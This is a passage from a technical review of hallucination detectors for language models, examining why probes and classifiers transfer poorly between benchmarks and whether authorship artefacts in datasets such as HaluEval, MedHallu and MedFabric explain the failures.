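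Some transfers scored far below chance. On Nemotron-4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that neurons which indicate errors in one subject can indicate correct answers in another. A simpler explanation may be that the model says "yes" too often about code and "no" too often about morality. Most of its errors would then be "yes" in one dataset and "no" in the other, so a classifier that had learned only which answer the model gave would be right on code and systematically wrong on morality. A classifier given only the model's answer would test this, much as the data-to-text rule did for RAGTruth. The test sets were also small, with 26 to 264 answers. With 26 answers, the standard error near chance is at least 0.11.

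### Same subject or same kind of question

A shared subject isn't enough for a probe to transfer well between datasets. *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested probes within medicine that scored 0.77 to 0.86 in their main tests. Between four medical datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.82. Transfer was good between two parts of PubMedQA, but close to chance from PubMedQA to questions from medical exams. These differ in format, as PubMedQA asks yes-or-no questions about research findings and the exam questions offer a list of options.

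Cavus, Sabu and colleagues did nearly the reverse in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They kept to factual questions with fairly short answers but changed the subject, from general trivia (TriviaQA) to biomedicine (BioASQ) and questions people had typed into a search engine (NQ-Open). On Gemma 3 4B, all six transfers were above chance:

| Trained on | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
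| TriviaQA | **0.81** | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| BioASQ | 0.63 | **0.97** | 0.65 |
| NQ-Open | 0.68 | 0.81 | **0.70** |

The average was 0.83 on the training dataset and 0.73 on the others, a drop less than half as large as the one Vaddi and Vaddi found. The classifier trained on trivia even did slightly better on NQ-Open than the one trained on NQ-Open itself.

Part of the difference may come from how Cavus and colleagues chose their examples. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model always or never got right. This removes the borderline cases, which makes the classifier's task easier.

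The BioASQ classifier was the best on its own data and the worst elsewhere, possibly because it relied on something specific to BioASQ, such as the length of the reference answers. A response counted as correct only if it contained the reference answer word for word, which is unlikely when that answer is long. A classifier could therefore score well by recognising questions that call for long answers.

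Transfer didn't require shared neurons. The TriviaQA and BioASQ classifiers each used about ten of 348,160 neurons and shared four, which would almost never happen by chance. The BioASQ and NQ-Open classifiers shared none, yet the NQ-Open classifier had an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ. A lack of overlap is therefore poor evidence that the underlying errors differ.

### Training on six benchmarks and testing on a seventh

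*CHORD* reports less discouraging results on transfer. Unlike the pilot test described earlier, a further experiment kept the model fixed, trained each detector on six benchmarks and tested it on a seventh. These benchmarks covered several kinds of question answering, school mathematics, programming and calls to software tools. The experiment was repeated for eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

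Four existing trained detectors averaged 0.64 to 0.68, while CHORD, which analyses how activations at different layers and tokens relate to each other, averaged 0.78. When the same four were transferred to a new family of models instead, they averaged 0.50 to 0.52. The paper attributes this difference mainly to the mismatch between models' activations, though the training data also differed.

An AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68 is modest. InterrogateLLM, which needs no training and checks whether the model can reconstruct the question from its answer, averaged 0.715. The experiment also included no detectors trained on the seventh benchmark, so the performance lost in transfer can't be measured.

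In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues trained and tested Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe on Qwen3-14B's tool calls, and it scored 0.88. In CHORD, the same type of probe scored 0.72 on the same model's tool calls after training on the other six benchmarks. This suggests that transfer lowers the score by roughly 0.16, but the two figures aren't fully comparable, because CHORD counts refusals as correct and OpenHalDet leaves them out.

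OpenHalDet also shows that the rankings of methods can change considerably between tasks without any transfer, even when training is done separately on each dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe called PRISM ranked first of 17 detector variants on question answering and twelfth on multilingual reading comprehension. EigenScore, which measures how much the activations vary across several sampled answers, ranked fourteenth on question answering and first on programming. Small differences in rank mean little, particularly for programming, where one of the two datasets has only 164 problems. But a method that does badly on a new task may be unsuited to it, in which case new training data wouldn't fix the problem.

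### Why some results are near chance and others are not

These are the average AUROCs of trained detectors in the main experiments:

| Experiment | Training → test | Own dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubanowska and colleagues | RAGTruth → SQuAD (linear probe) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | One subject → another | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Cavus and colleagues | One question-answering dataset → another | 0.83 | 0.73 |
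| *CHORD*, existing detectors | Six benchmarks → a seventh | Not reported | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| *CHORD*, existing detectors | Two model families → a third | Not reported | 0.50 to 0.52 |

Changing the model explains only the result in the last row. The other experiments all kept the model fixed, and some still produced results near chance.

The number of training datasets probably matters more, and the geometry from the section on distribution shift suggests why. Suppose that in every dataset, errors shift the activations by the same distance. Part of this shift is common to all datasets, and the rest is specific to one dataset and at right angles to everything else. Let *a* be the common part's share of the squared length. A probe trained on *n* datasets points along the average of their shifts, and the cosine of its angle to the shift in a new dataset is

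cos θ = *a* / √(*a* + (1 − *a*)/*n*).

As *n* grows, the specific parts average out and the common part remains. With *a* = 0.2 and a separation of *d* = 1.5, the formula AUROC = Φ(*d* cos θ / √2) gives:

| Training data | AUROC on a new dataset |
|---|---|
| One other dataset | 0.58 |
| Six other datasets | 0.64 |
| Very many other datasets | 0.68 |
| The new dataset itself | 0.86 |

The values of *a* and *d* are illustrative, but the results are close to those of the real experiments. A detector trained on one dataset can therefore score near chance on another even if the datasets share a signal that it could find by training on several.

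Detectors don't always need varied training data to transfer, though. *TriLens* (2026) describes a detector based on the model's uncertainty at each layer. After training on one of four benchmarks, it averaged 0.85 on the other three, compared with 0.91 on the benchmark it was trained on. Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe fell from 0.78 to 0.68 in the same test. Similarity between the benchmarks, which included TriviaQA, SQuAD and HaluEval, may have helped, as it probably did for Cavus and colleagues.

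Training on several datasets doesn't always make a probe transfer well. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) trained the same type of probe on three datasets and tested it on a fourth. Its macro F1 was 0.66 to 0.74 on three collections of mostly open questions, but 0.56 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Differences in format don't fully explain how well probes transfer. For Qwen3-14B in CHORD, this type of probe scored 0.71 on mathematics and 0.72 on tool calls, slightly more than on any of the four question-answering benchmarks, although its training data contained no other mathematics or tool calls.

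The experiments also differ in whether the labelling rules stayed the same across datasets. CHORD applied one labelling procedure to all seven benchmarks, and Cavus and colleagues used one matching rule for all three of theirs, but the definition of an error changed between RAGTruth and SQuAD.

Finally, some apparent failures are due to the threshold. The NQ-Open classifier that had an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ had a balanced accuracy of only 0.54 there. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of hallucinated and correct answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.)

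### Large losses without a change of type

None of these experiments labelled errors by type, so they can't show how much of a loss came from a change of type. They do show that a detector can fail even when the type hardly changes. In five of Vaddi and Vaddi's six subjects, the model picks from a fixed set of answers, so every error is a wrong choice. The average AUROC still fell from 0.77 to 0.56 when a detector was moved from one of these five subjects to another. A loss of 0.2 in an experiment that changes both the dataset and the type could therefore come from the change of dataset alone.

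The results also count against the strongest claim about transfer, that detectors trained on one type of error never work on another. A wrong tool call has little in common with a popular misconception or a wrong answer to a trivia question, but detectors trained without any tool calls still caught some wrong ones. They may have detected uncertainty or difficulty, which would help with many types of error but not with confident fabrications.

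These experiments would be much more informative if answers in the test benchmark were labelled by hallucination type. Researchers could then measure how much AUROC a detector loses, relative to one trained on the test benchmark, on types that were common in its training data and on types that were rare or absent. The change of dataset would be the same for both groups, so a larger loss on the rare or absent types would suggest that type is one cause of the loss.

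## Whether detectors learn the type or the way the examples were made

Type labels alone wouldn't make such a comparison safe, because a dataset's makers may have produced one type of error differently from another. The difference that researchers most often suspect is authorship. The argument has four steps:

1. Many datasets pair human-written correct answers with model-written errors.
2. A detector trained on such a dataset can score well by recognising the author's style.
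3. The signs of authorship differ between datasets.
4. The detector therefore fails on a new dataset, even if the errors in both share a signal that it could have learned.

The geometry from the section on distribution shift gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Suppose errors of every type shift the activations by 0.7 standard deviations in one shared direction, and the difference in style shifts them by 1.4 in a direction at right angles to it. A probe trained on data with both shifts learns their sum. Its AUROC on a new dataset then depends on who wrote the answers there:

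| Style difference in the new dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The same as in training | 0.87 |
| None | 0.59 |
| In another direction, at right angles to both | 0.59 |
| Reversed (a model wrote the correct answers and people wrote the errors) | 0.25 |

A probe trained on data without a style difference would score 0.69 in every row. The drop from 0.87 to 0.59 would look like a failure to transfer between types, even though the errors carry the same signal in both datasets. These numbers are invented, so whether real detectors behave this way depends on how well each step of the argument holds.

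### Who wrote the answers

Some benchmarks take their correct and wrong answers from different sources. In the largest part of HaluEval (2023), one of the most widely used benchmarks, ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers by two methods, and a filter kept the more difficult ones. In MedHallu, the correct answers come from biomedical abstracts and the errors from Qwen2.5-14B.

But many of the poor transfer results come from data without such pairs. In Vaddi and Vaddi's experiments, in CHORD, and in the test on SQuAD, the model under study wrote both the right and the wrong answers. In TruthfulQA, people wrote both.

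RAGTruth has a weaker version of this problem. Six language models wrote all its answers, and some hallucinate far more often than others, so a detector can score better by recognising which model wrote an answer. The effect seems to be small, since pooling the six models raised Rathmayr and colleagues' AUROC by only about 0.03.

### Telling the answers apart without checking any facts

To show how detectable authorship can be, Kwok and colleagues ran a pair of MedHallu answers about preventing abnormal bone growth through GPTZero, an online detector of AI writing. GPTZero rated the hallucinated answer 72% AI-written and the correct one 3%, although the two use mostly the same words.

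One pair proves little, but they also ran a systematic test. They trained some classifiers on style alone (the length of words and sentences, punctuation, and the share of function words and hedges) and another on the frequencies of words and word pairs. None of these classifiers can check a fact. The table gives their balanced accuracy, for which guessing is 50%:

| Answers | Style | Word frequencies | Median overlap within a pair |
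|---|---|---|---|
| MedHallu (human-written truths, model-written errors) | 80.4% | 88.1% | 0.23 |
| MedFabric errors with the original human-written truths | 71.6% | 69.7% | 0.54 |
| MedFabric as released (GPT-4o wrote both) | 41.7% | 31.0% | 0.95 |

The MedHallu figures are good evidence that a detector could score well on that dataset without learning anything about hallucination, but they don't prove that authorship is the only cue. For instance, someone who leaves out the details of an answer may also write shorter sentences, and the shorter sentences would then be a sign of the error itself.

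MedFabric's pipeline is designed to remove such cues. GPT-4o rewrites each correct answer before inserting the error, so the same model writes both versions. The altered answer must then overlap enough with the rewritten one, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, must mistake it for the correct answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again.

The overlap measure is ROUGE-L recall, which is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, divided by the length of the correct answer. If the correct answer is "Penicillin stops bacteria from building their cell walls", replacing "walls" with "membranes" keeps seven of the eight words, so the overlap is 7/8, or 0.88, which is above the minimum of 0.7. The invented 2019 trial from the first section shares only "penicillin" and "bacteria" with the correct answer, so its overlap is 0.25 and the pipeline would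 discard it. The pipeline apparently allows some exceptions, since only 85% of the released pairs meet the minimum.

Filtering by the judge's choice is also noisy. When Kwok and colleagues tested two Qwen models on the finished pairs, the models gave the same verdict in both orders only 51% to 54% of the time. If GPT-4o has a similar bias, some altered answers passed because of their position, not because they were convincing.

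### What MedFabric's drop does and doesn't isolate

Surface features no longer distinguish true statements from false ones in the released version of MedFabric, where both now have the same author and share nearly all their words. The shared author may not be the only cause, since two almost identical sentences are hard to tell apart whoever wrote them. The overlap in wording probably matters, because the word-frequency classifier dropped from 88% to 70% between the first two rows of the table, while the authors were still a human and a model.

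A simple experiment would separate the two explanations. Kwok and colleagues could have GPT-4o independently rewrite each human-written answer a second time, then pair this version with the existing error. The author would be the same, but the texts would overlap much less. If surface features still failed, authorship would be the likely reason for their earlier success.

The 31% needs explaining, since a classifier without any information should score about 50%. The most likely cause is how the data was split. Kwok and colleagues pooled all the answers and divided them into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth. If they didn't keep pairs together, about 80% of the test answers had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training data. A classifier that matches a test answer to its near-copy will label it wrongly. This effect could also hide a weak surface cue, so the low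 scores don't show that MedFabric has none. One style classifier reached 55.9%, which Kwok and colleagues attribute to the few fabrications that are longer because they add a clause.

They also report that a fine-tuned DeBERTa gave every answer the same label (a macro F1 of 33.3) "once the style shortcut is removed". This fits the idea that DeBERTa had relied on style in the earlier transfer test, where it did well. But it would probably have failed here even if it had never used style, because it is a small model with limited medical knowledge, it had at most 774 answers to learn from, and nothing in the sentence about TNF-α shows that IL-6 is wrong.

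### A text-only control for 22 detectors

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for artefacts across a much wider range of methods. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets, mainly using Llama-3.3-70B, and repeated the tests for a few detectors on 11 other models.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's control measures how similar the wording of a hallucinated answer is to that of the reference answer. It represents each answer as a list of word counts, gives rare words more weight, and computes the cosine similarity between the two lists. It does not use a model's activations or probabilities. If a detector's AUROC is less than 0.05 above the control's, they treat the detector's score as a likely artefact.

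| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | – | 0.77 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| HaMI | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own detector, a linear probe on the differences between a model's hidden states at four upper layers. HaMI is another trained detector, and SelfCheckGPT checks whether repeated answers contradict each other. (The sixth dataset, on law, defeated nearly every method.)

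Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that only Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe and DRIFT are consistently reliable. Both averaged 0.88 on HaluBench over the 12 models. A variant of DRIFT that joins the hidden states did equally well, so the differences between layers add little. But on TruthfulQA, DRIFT is only 0.04 above the control and fails the 0.05 rule, so of the two, only Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe passes on both datasets.

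The control provides limited evidence about authorship because it uses the reference answer, which a detector in use would not have. A high score shows that correct and hallucinated answers are worded differently, but not that the wording alone reveals which answer is hallucinated. The published formula also gives only one value per pair of answers, so it doesn't specify how the control ranks one above the other.

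Hussain and Kantarcioglu focus mostly on a cruder artefact. In four of their six datasets, the prompt contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer, so a detector can pick up the label from the prompt. Other researchers can avoid this set-up because the datasets store the two answers separately.

The clearest sign of an artefact is that DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to HaluEval questions. This drop of 0.34 is about as large as many reported failures to transfer, even though the questions came from the same dataset. But not all of it can be attributed to artefacts, because a model answering freely probably makes different kinds of errors from those ChatGPT makes when asked to invent them.

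Some of the figures also conflict. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in the appendix, and the control's score on HaluBench is 0.77 in the results but about 0.50 in a diagram. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as unsolved because all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their results include a score of 0.78 on it. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes did far better on RAGTruth, but they were trained on some 15,000 answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 400, which is probably too few for this dataset.

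### What happens when DRIFT moves between datasets

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also trained DRIFT on each of the six datasets and tested it on the others. The 30 transfers average 0.50, and they conclude that the signal is specific to each dataset. But on three of the datasets DRIFT scored below 0.5 even after training on them, so it had nothing to transfer. These are the results for the other three:

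| Trained on | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | **0.64** | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.52 | **0.60** | 0.59 |
| HaluBench | 0.56 | 0.60 | **0.80** |

Here the average is 0.68 on the training dataset and 0.60 on the others, so about half of the margin over chance remained. This failure is much milder than the average over all 30 suggests.

Probes trained on HaluEval transferred best to HaluBench, possibly because both benchmarks contain the same kind of artefact. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as freely generated answers, but *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) lists it among the benchmarks whose errors a model wrote on request. HaluBench also reuses material from HaluEval. If the benchmarks do share an artefact, the 0.91 scored by the two surviving probes may partly reflect how the examples were written.

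### Marín's three geometric types

Marín makes the most direct case that benchmarks mislead detectors about transfer. The method uses a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers such that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. After scaling to length 1, each text is a point on a sphere, and the angle θ between two points measures how different the texts are. Around each question *q* there is a region of plausible answers, which share the topic, names and phrasing of the correct one. Marín distinguishes three types of hallucination by where the answer *r* falls:

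- Unfaithfulness: the answer ignores the source *c* and stays closer to the question, so θ(*r*, *q*) / θ(*r*, *c*) is below 1.
- Confabulation: the answer lies outside the plausible region. An example is that FDIC, the US deposit insurer, stands for "Federal Department of Inflation Control".
- Factual error within the frame: the answer lies inside the region but is wrong, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

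Sentence encoders learn from which words appear together, not from whether statements are true. Marín therefore predicts that they can reveal the first two types of hallucination but not factual errors within the frame.

The results broadly agree. On 10,000 HaluEval questions, the ratio of angles averaged 1.18 for correct answers and 0.91 for hallucinated ones, and the average AUROC over five encoders was 0.81. On TruthfulQA, where true and false answers concern the same topic, an angle-based score had an AUROC of 0.48. MedFabric's edits are nearly all errors within the frame, and Kwok and colleagues found that three sentence encoders scored only 41 to 48 macro F1 on them. So at least for this family of detectors, the similarity between true and false answers is enough to explain the failure on MedFabric, regardless of who wrote the answers.

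For confabulation, Marín uses a direction instead of a ratio. Each answer's displacement from its question, scaled to length 1, is

δ(*q*, *r*) = (φ(*r*) − φ(*q*)) / |φ(*r*) − φ(*q*)|,

where φ gives a text's point on the sphere. Averaging δ over many correct answers and rescaling gives a reference direction μ. The score of a new answer is the cosine δ · μ, and a low value suggests that the answer has gone somewhere correct answers don't go.

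### Does one direction work for every subject?

An earlier version of Marín's paper compared how well this direction transfers for model-written and human-written errors. The benchmark results were as follows:

| Direction from | HaluEval questions | HaluEval dialogue | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | **0.99** | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.38 | **0.68** | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.57 | **0.76** |

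The average AUROC was 0.81 within a benchmark and 0.50 across benchmarks. The directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of −0.07.

For the human-written errors, Marín used 142 confabulations about finance, medicine and law. A single direction for all three subjects had an AUROC of 0.96, and directions fitted to each question's neighbourhood did little better. Performance fell by only 3.8% across subjects. Marín concludes that detectors trained on benchmarks learn how models write when asked to lie, and that real confabulations share a signature.

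The data doesn't support this conclusion very well. The benchmark test applies a direction learned on one dataset to datasets with different tasks, whereas the human-written test applies it across subjects in a single dataset. The scores of 0.50 and 0.96 would therefore probably differ even if the same person had written every error.

The direction μ is also computed only from correct answers. A low cosine between the μ of two datasets means that correct answers relate to their questions differently in each, for example because one dataset's answers are short names and the other's are conversational replies. The cosine can't show how a model writes when asked to lie, because μ is computed without such text.

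Who wrote the errors doesn't predict every result in the table. The direction transferred poorly between the two parts of HaluEval, even though ChatGPT wrote the errors in both. It did no better on TruthfulQA, where people wrote the false answers.

### One person's wrong answers

The May 2026 version of the paper has a larger human-written dataset, with 212 pairs of answers in nine subjects. The largest groups are Python programming (47), finance (40) and medicine (40), and the smallest are law and general knowledge (11 each) and geography (10). For each question, Marín prepared a correct answer from authoritative sources, and then someone without expertise answered from memory. The two answers had to be within 20% of each other in length, and they average 56 and 57 words.

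This is a sensible way to get errors without telling anyone to write them. The errors vary in how far they stray from the topic's usual vocabulary. When asked about a type of US retirement account, the writer invented tax rules but kept to the vocabulary of finance. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the writer described correcting protein folding, using words from another part of biology. Marín expects errors like the one about CRISPR to be the easiest to detect.

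But a single English-speaking person wrote all 212 wrong answers, and the correct ones came from elsewhere, so this dataset has its own shortcut, which is authorship. If this person has a recognisable style, a detector that learned it would work equally well in finance, medicine and law, and its results would look like evidence of a universal sign of confabulation. Marín acknowledges that the results may reflect one person's habits. More answers from the same writer wouldn't help, but a few dozen from each of ten writers would let researchers test the detector on people absent from the training data.

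There are also too few answers in each subject to examine the subjects separately. With 11 correct and 11 wrong answers about law, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.07.

The May version includes a more useful comparison, in which a model wrote errors for the same questions. These were about as hard to detect as the human-written errors. They should have been easier to detect if the instruction to lie had left a strong trace in them. So, at least for sentence encoders, whether a person or a model wrote the error seems to matter less than the earlier version suggested.

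### Errors in peer reviews

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of false claims in reviews of scientific papers, provides more evidence against the authorship explanation. It uses about 38,000 human-written reviews from the AI conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. Qwen3-32B rewrote individual sentences to insert a specified error, such as a wrong number or a claim attributed to the wrong source, and a further check discarded edits that didn't change the meaning. A claim counts as hallucinated if the paper under review doesn't support it.

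Fine-tuned models scored much higher than prompted ones. On individual sentences, a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B had an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.74 for the best prompted method. Even a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.81, while GPT-5.2 with a prompt scored 0.71. Training taught the small model either to check reviews or to spot the sentences that Qwen had edited.

Lin and colleagues had two other models, Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, insert the errors in new test sets. The F1 of detectors trained only on Qwen's edits changed by 0.01 to 0.02 on average. This rules out a dependence on quirks peculiar to Qwen, but the detectors could still be using the authorship shortcut and recognising model-written text in general, because the correct sentences were still human-written and the wrong ones came from a model. The same shortcut could explain their transfer results between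 the two conferences, where F1 stayed within 0.04 of that of a detector trained on the target conference.

Their result on real reviews is much harder to explain by authorship. They annotated 1,161 NeurIPS reviews by hand and found 20 false claims, none of them inserted. A detector trained only on inserted errors from ICLR caught all 20, with a false positive rate of 22.1%. A detector that flagged 22.1% of everything at random would have practically no chance of catching all 20, and recognising edited sentences wouldn't have helped.

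Some reviewers may have used a language model to write their reviews, and such reviews may contain more false claims. This would explain the result only if nearly all 20 errors came from model-written text.

The detector caught 20 errors out of 20, but with so small a sample its true catch rate could be as low as 83%, and lower still if the annotators missed errors that the detector also missed. It isn't very practical yet because it raises too many false alarms. If its false positive rate applies to whole reviews, it wrongly flagged about 250 of them, and only 7% of its alarms were right. In a separate check, some false alarms occurred because a reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper.

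The result still shows that a detector trained on artificial errors can learn something that works on natural ones. It is weaker evidence about transfer between types, because Lin and colleagues chose their inserted errors to cover the mistakes that reviewers plausibly make.

### Which failures authorship can explain

The authorship shortcut requires correct and wrong answers with different authors in the training data. This condition is enough to rule it out for several of the main results:

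| Result | Who wrote the correct and wrong answers | Could the shortcut explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT falls from 0.96 on HaluEval's answers to 0.62 on a model's own | Different authors, then one model | Yes, at least partly |
| BERT and ELECTRA fail on fabrications in Kwok and colleagues' transfer test | Unknown, but probably different authors | Possibly, though failed training could too |
| Probes fail between RAGTruth and SQuAD | Llama 2 7B wrote both | No |
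| Classifiers fail between Vaddi and Vaddi's subjects | The tested model wrote both | No |
| Probes fail between the fields of a citation | Qwen2.5-32B wrote both | No |
| Detectors trained on MedFabric fail on MedFabric | GPT-4o wrote both | No |

Lee and colleagues' direction for HaluEval may partly reflect ChatGPT's style, because a detector can use authorship as a shortcut on that dataset. But people wrote the replies in both TruthfulQA and FaithDial, and the cosines between those two datasets' directions were hardly higher than those between TruthfulQA's and HaluEval's. Removing the authorship difference would therefore probably not bring the directions close together.

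Some of the failures in the table could still come from other artefacts, such as the task cue in RAGTruth and the model's possible preference for one answer in Vaddi and Vaddi's datasets. These artefacts don't depend on who wrote the answers, so giving both classes the same author, as MedFabric does, wouldn't remove them.

Detectors trained on MedFabric do no better than guessing on its held-out pairs, and an artefact of how the examples were made cannot explain this. The training and test examples come from the same pipeline, so any cue in one should also be in the other. GPT-4o also did poorly without the right passage, though it saw only five examples in its prompt and so had little chance to learn a shortcut. These detectors lacked the fact that settles the question, and neither a different mix of types nor a cleaner dataset would have supplied it.

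## Signals that do transfer, and detectors built for several types

Detectors have done better on unfamiliar material when they can read the source an answer should be based on. In two studies, a separate observer model read the source and the answer together, and a linear probe on the observer's activations still worked on data outside its training set.

### Probes that read the source

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) used summaries of news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail and XSum collections. A GPT-4.1 model replaced one sentence of each summary, either with a sentence based only on the article or with one containing a made-up detail. The observer, Gemma-2-9B, read the article and the new text, and the probe used Gemma's activations at the last full stop.

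Within each collection the probe had an F1 of 0.97 to 0.99, and it lost very little when trained on one collection and tested on the other. The F1 of a simple measure of word overlap between summary and article fell from 0.78 to 0.42. Part of that fall may be a threshold problem, since even faithful XSum summaries share fewer words with their articles than summaries in the other collection do.

Only the news outlet and the style of the summaries varied here, while the kind of error, the instructions, the model that wrote the sentences and the observer stayed the same. Authorship can't explain the result, because one model wrote both the correct and the wrong sentences. But the two instructions could have left traces in the text, and those traces would be the same in both collections.

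Judging by other experiments in the paper, the probe may mostly separate new information from repeated information. On a million passages of ordinary text, its lowest scores went to passages that repeat themselves. O'Neill and colleagues also added a probe's direction to a smaller Gemma model's activations as it wrote summaries. At the strongest setting, 86% of the summaries contained hallucinations and fewer than 5% were repetitive. When they reversed the direction, 35% contained hallucinations and 84% were repetitive. Separating new information from repeated information would be enough to catch an invented detail in any news article, but it could miss a contradiction that reuses the source's own words. A probe trained on short stories whose last sentence contradicts an earlier one (a bald man goes for a haircut, say) had an F1 of only 0.75 on such stories. O'Neill and colleagues report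 no score for the news probe on these stories, which would have tested whether it transfers to a different type of error.

Rathmayr and colleagues tested their probe on answers from a model it had not been trained on. In RAGTruth, six models answered the same 2,514 prompts, so the researchers could refit the probe without one model's answers and then test it on that model. The first version kept the other five models' answers to the test prompts in the training data, and a stricter version removed them. In the stricter version, the AUROC changed by −0.003 on average, and by −0.018 to +0.013 for individual models, which suggests that testing on an unseen model lowers AUROC by about 0.02 at most. However, the annotators, tasks and observer stayed the same, and all six models date from 2023.

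The same probes did less evenly on HaluEval, where the errors, the labelling rule and the source material all changed. These are the AUROCs for the four observers:

| Task | RAGTruth | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.84 to 0.94 |
| Summaries | 0.77 to 0.84 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| Dialogue | Not included | 0.68 to 0.80 |

The high scores on questions may be partly due to answer length. HaluEval's correct answers are often just a name or a date, while the wrong ones tend to be longer. On RAGTruth's questions, length alone has an AUROC of 0.71, so the probe could have learned to classify long answers as hallucinated. Scores on summaries fell by at least 0.10, even though both datasets include summarization.

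Both studies are good evidence for a shared signal of whether a source supports a text. Neither tested whether a probe trained on unsupported additions catches contradictions, or the reverse.

### Watching what happens after the first answer

Many questions come without a source. For these, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, propose SpikeScore, which relies on the tendency of models to contradict themselves in a long conversation that began with a wrong answer. It works as follows:

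1. Train Azaria and Mitchell's type of probe on one dataset.
2. After the model's first answer, keep sending follow-up prompts until there are 20 answers.
3. Score every answer with the probe, which gives *S*₁, …, *S*₂₀.
4. Find the sharpest bend in the series, the largest value of |*S*ₖ₊₁ − 2*S*ₖ + *S*ₖ₋₁|.
5. Flag the first answer if this value is above a threshold.

If three successive scores are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2, the value is |0.2 − 1.8 + 0.3| = 1.3. If they are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, it is 0. If an unfamiliar subject raises every score in a conversation by the same amount, the value doesn't change. Yeats and colleagues got a similar benefit by comparing each answer with altered versions of itself.

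Deng and colleagues used six datasets, which cover trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, conversation and mathematics. They trained on one and tested on the other five, and these are the average AUROCs:

| Model | Probe alone | ICR Probe | SpikeScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.569 | 0.746 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.576 | 0.744 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.571 | 0.738 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.579 | 0.744 | 0.787 |

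ICR Probe is a trained detector that tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer, and it needs no follow-up prompts. SpikeScore uses 19 extra answers, but on the smaller model of each family it improved on ICR Probe by less than 0.01.

Much of the signal seems to come from the instability rather than from anything the probe learned. When Deng and colleagues replaced the probe with perplexity, which needs no training, SpikeScore still averaged 0.67 to 0.72, against 0.60 to 0.64 for the perplexity of the first answer alone. But training data still matters. On Llama-3.1-8B, SpikeScore averaged 0.86 after training on the conversation dataset and 0.75 after training on common-sense questions. Untrained methods did about equally well on the two sets of test data, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap.

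The paper also derives a minimum AUROC from three conditions. The average SpikeScore of hallucinated answers must be at least twice that of correct ones, its standard deviation at most 2.5 times as large, and the standard deviation for correct answers at most 0.2 times their own average. If we set that average to 1, the two means differ by at least 1, and the difference between a random hallucinated answer and a random correct one has a variance of at most (2.5² + 1) × 0.2² = 0.29. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a variable can fall far below its mean, then gives

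AUROC ≥ 1² / (1² + 0.29) ≈ 0.775.

Deng and colleagues found that the conditions held on Llama-3.1-8B for a mixture of the five test datasets. But for three of the six training datasets, the average AUROC over the separate test datasets was below 0.775, so the bound doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular dataset.

This experiment varied the dataset and the task but not the model. Nobody labelled the errors by type, and SpikeScore probably doesn't suit all types equally. A model that has firmly learned a wrong mechanism may repeat it for all 20 turns. If the first answer is incomplete, such as "Penicillin kills bacteria", a follow-up question may bring out the missing detail without any contradiction.

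### Training on eleven types

A more direct remedy is to train the detector on labelled examples of every type. *HAD* uses 11 types, and its developers built the detector in four steps:

1. They decided which errors each task allows. A paraphrase must not omit anything, for example, whereas a story may invent things.
2. GPT-4o inserted one error of a chosen type into a correct text.
3. GPT-4o then checked the result against a list of criteria, and 82% of the texts passed.
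4. The developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 90,000 examples, a third of them correct, to name the type, mark the wrong words and write a correction.

On a test set of 2,248 texts, half of them correct, the detector was right 89.1% of the time about whether a text contained a hallucination. GPT-4o with a prompt managed 63.1%. The F1 scores below are for naming the exact type, so an error that the detector flags under the wrong label counts as a miss:

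| Type in HAD | Nearest type in MedHallu | Test examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of task | Misinterpretation | 40 | 0.63 |
| Ignored requirement | Misinterpretation | 102 | 0.47 |
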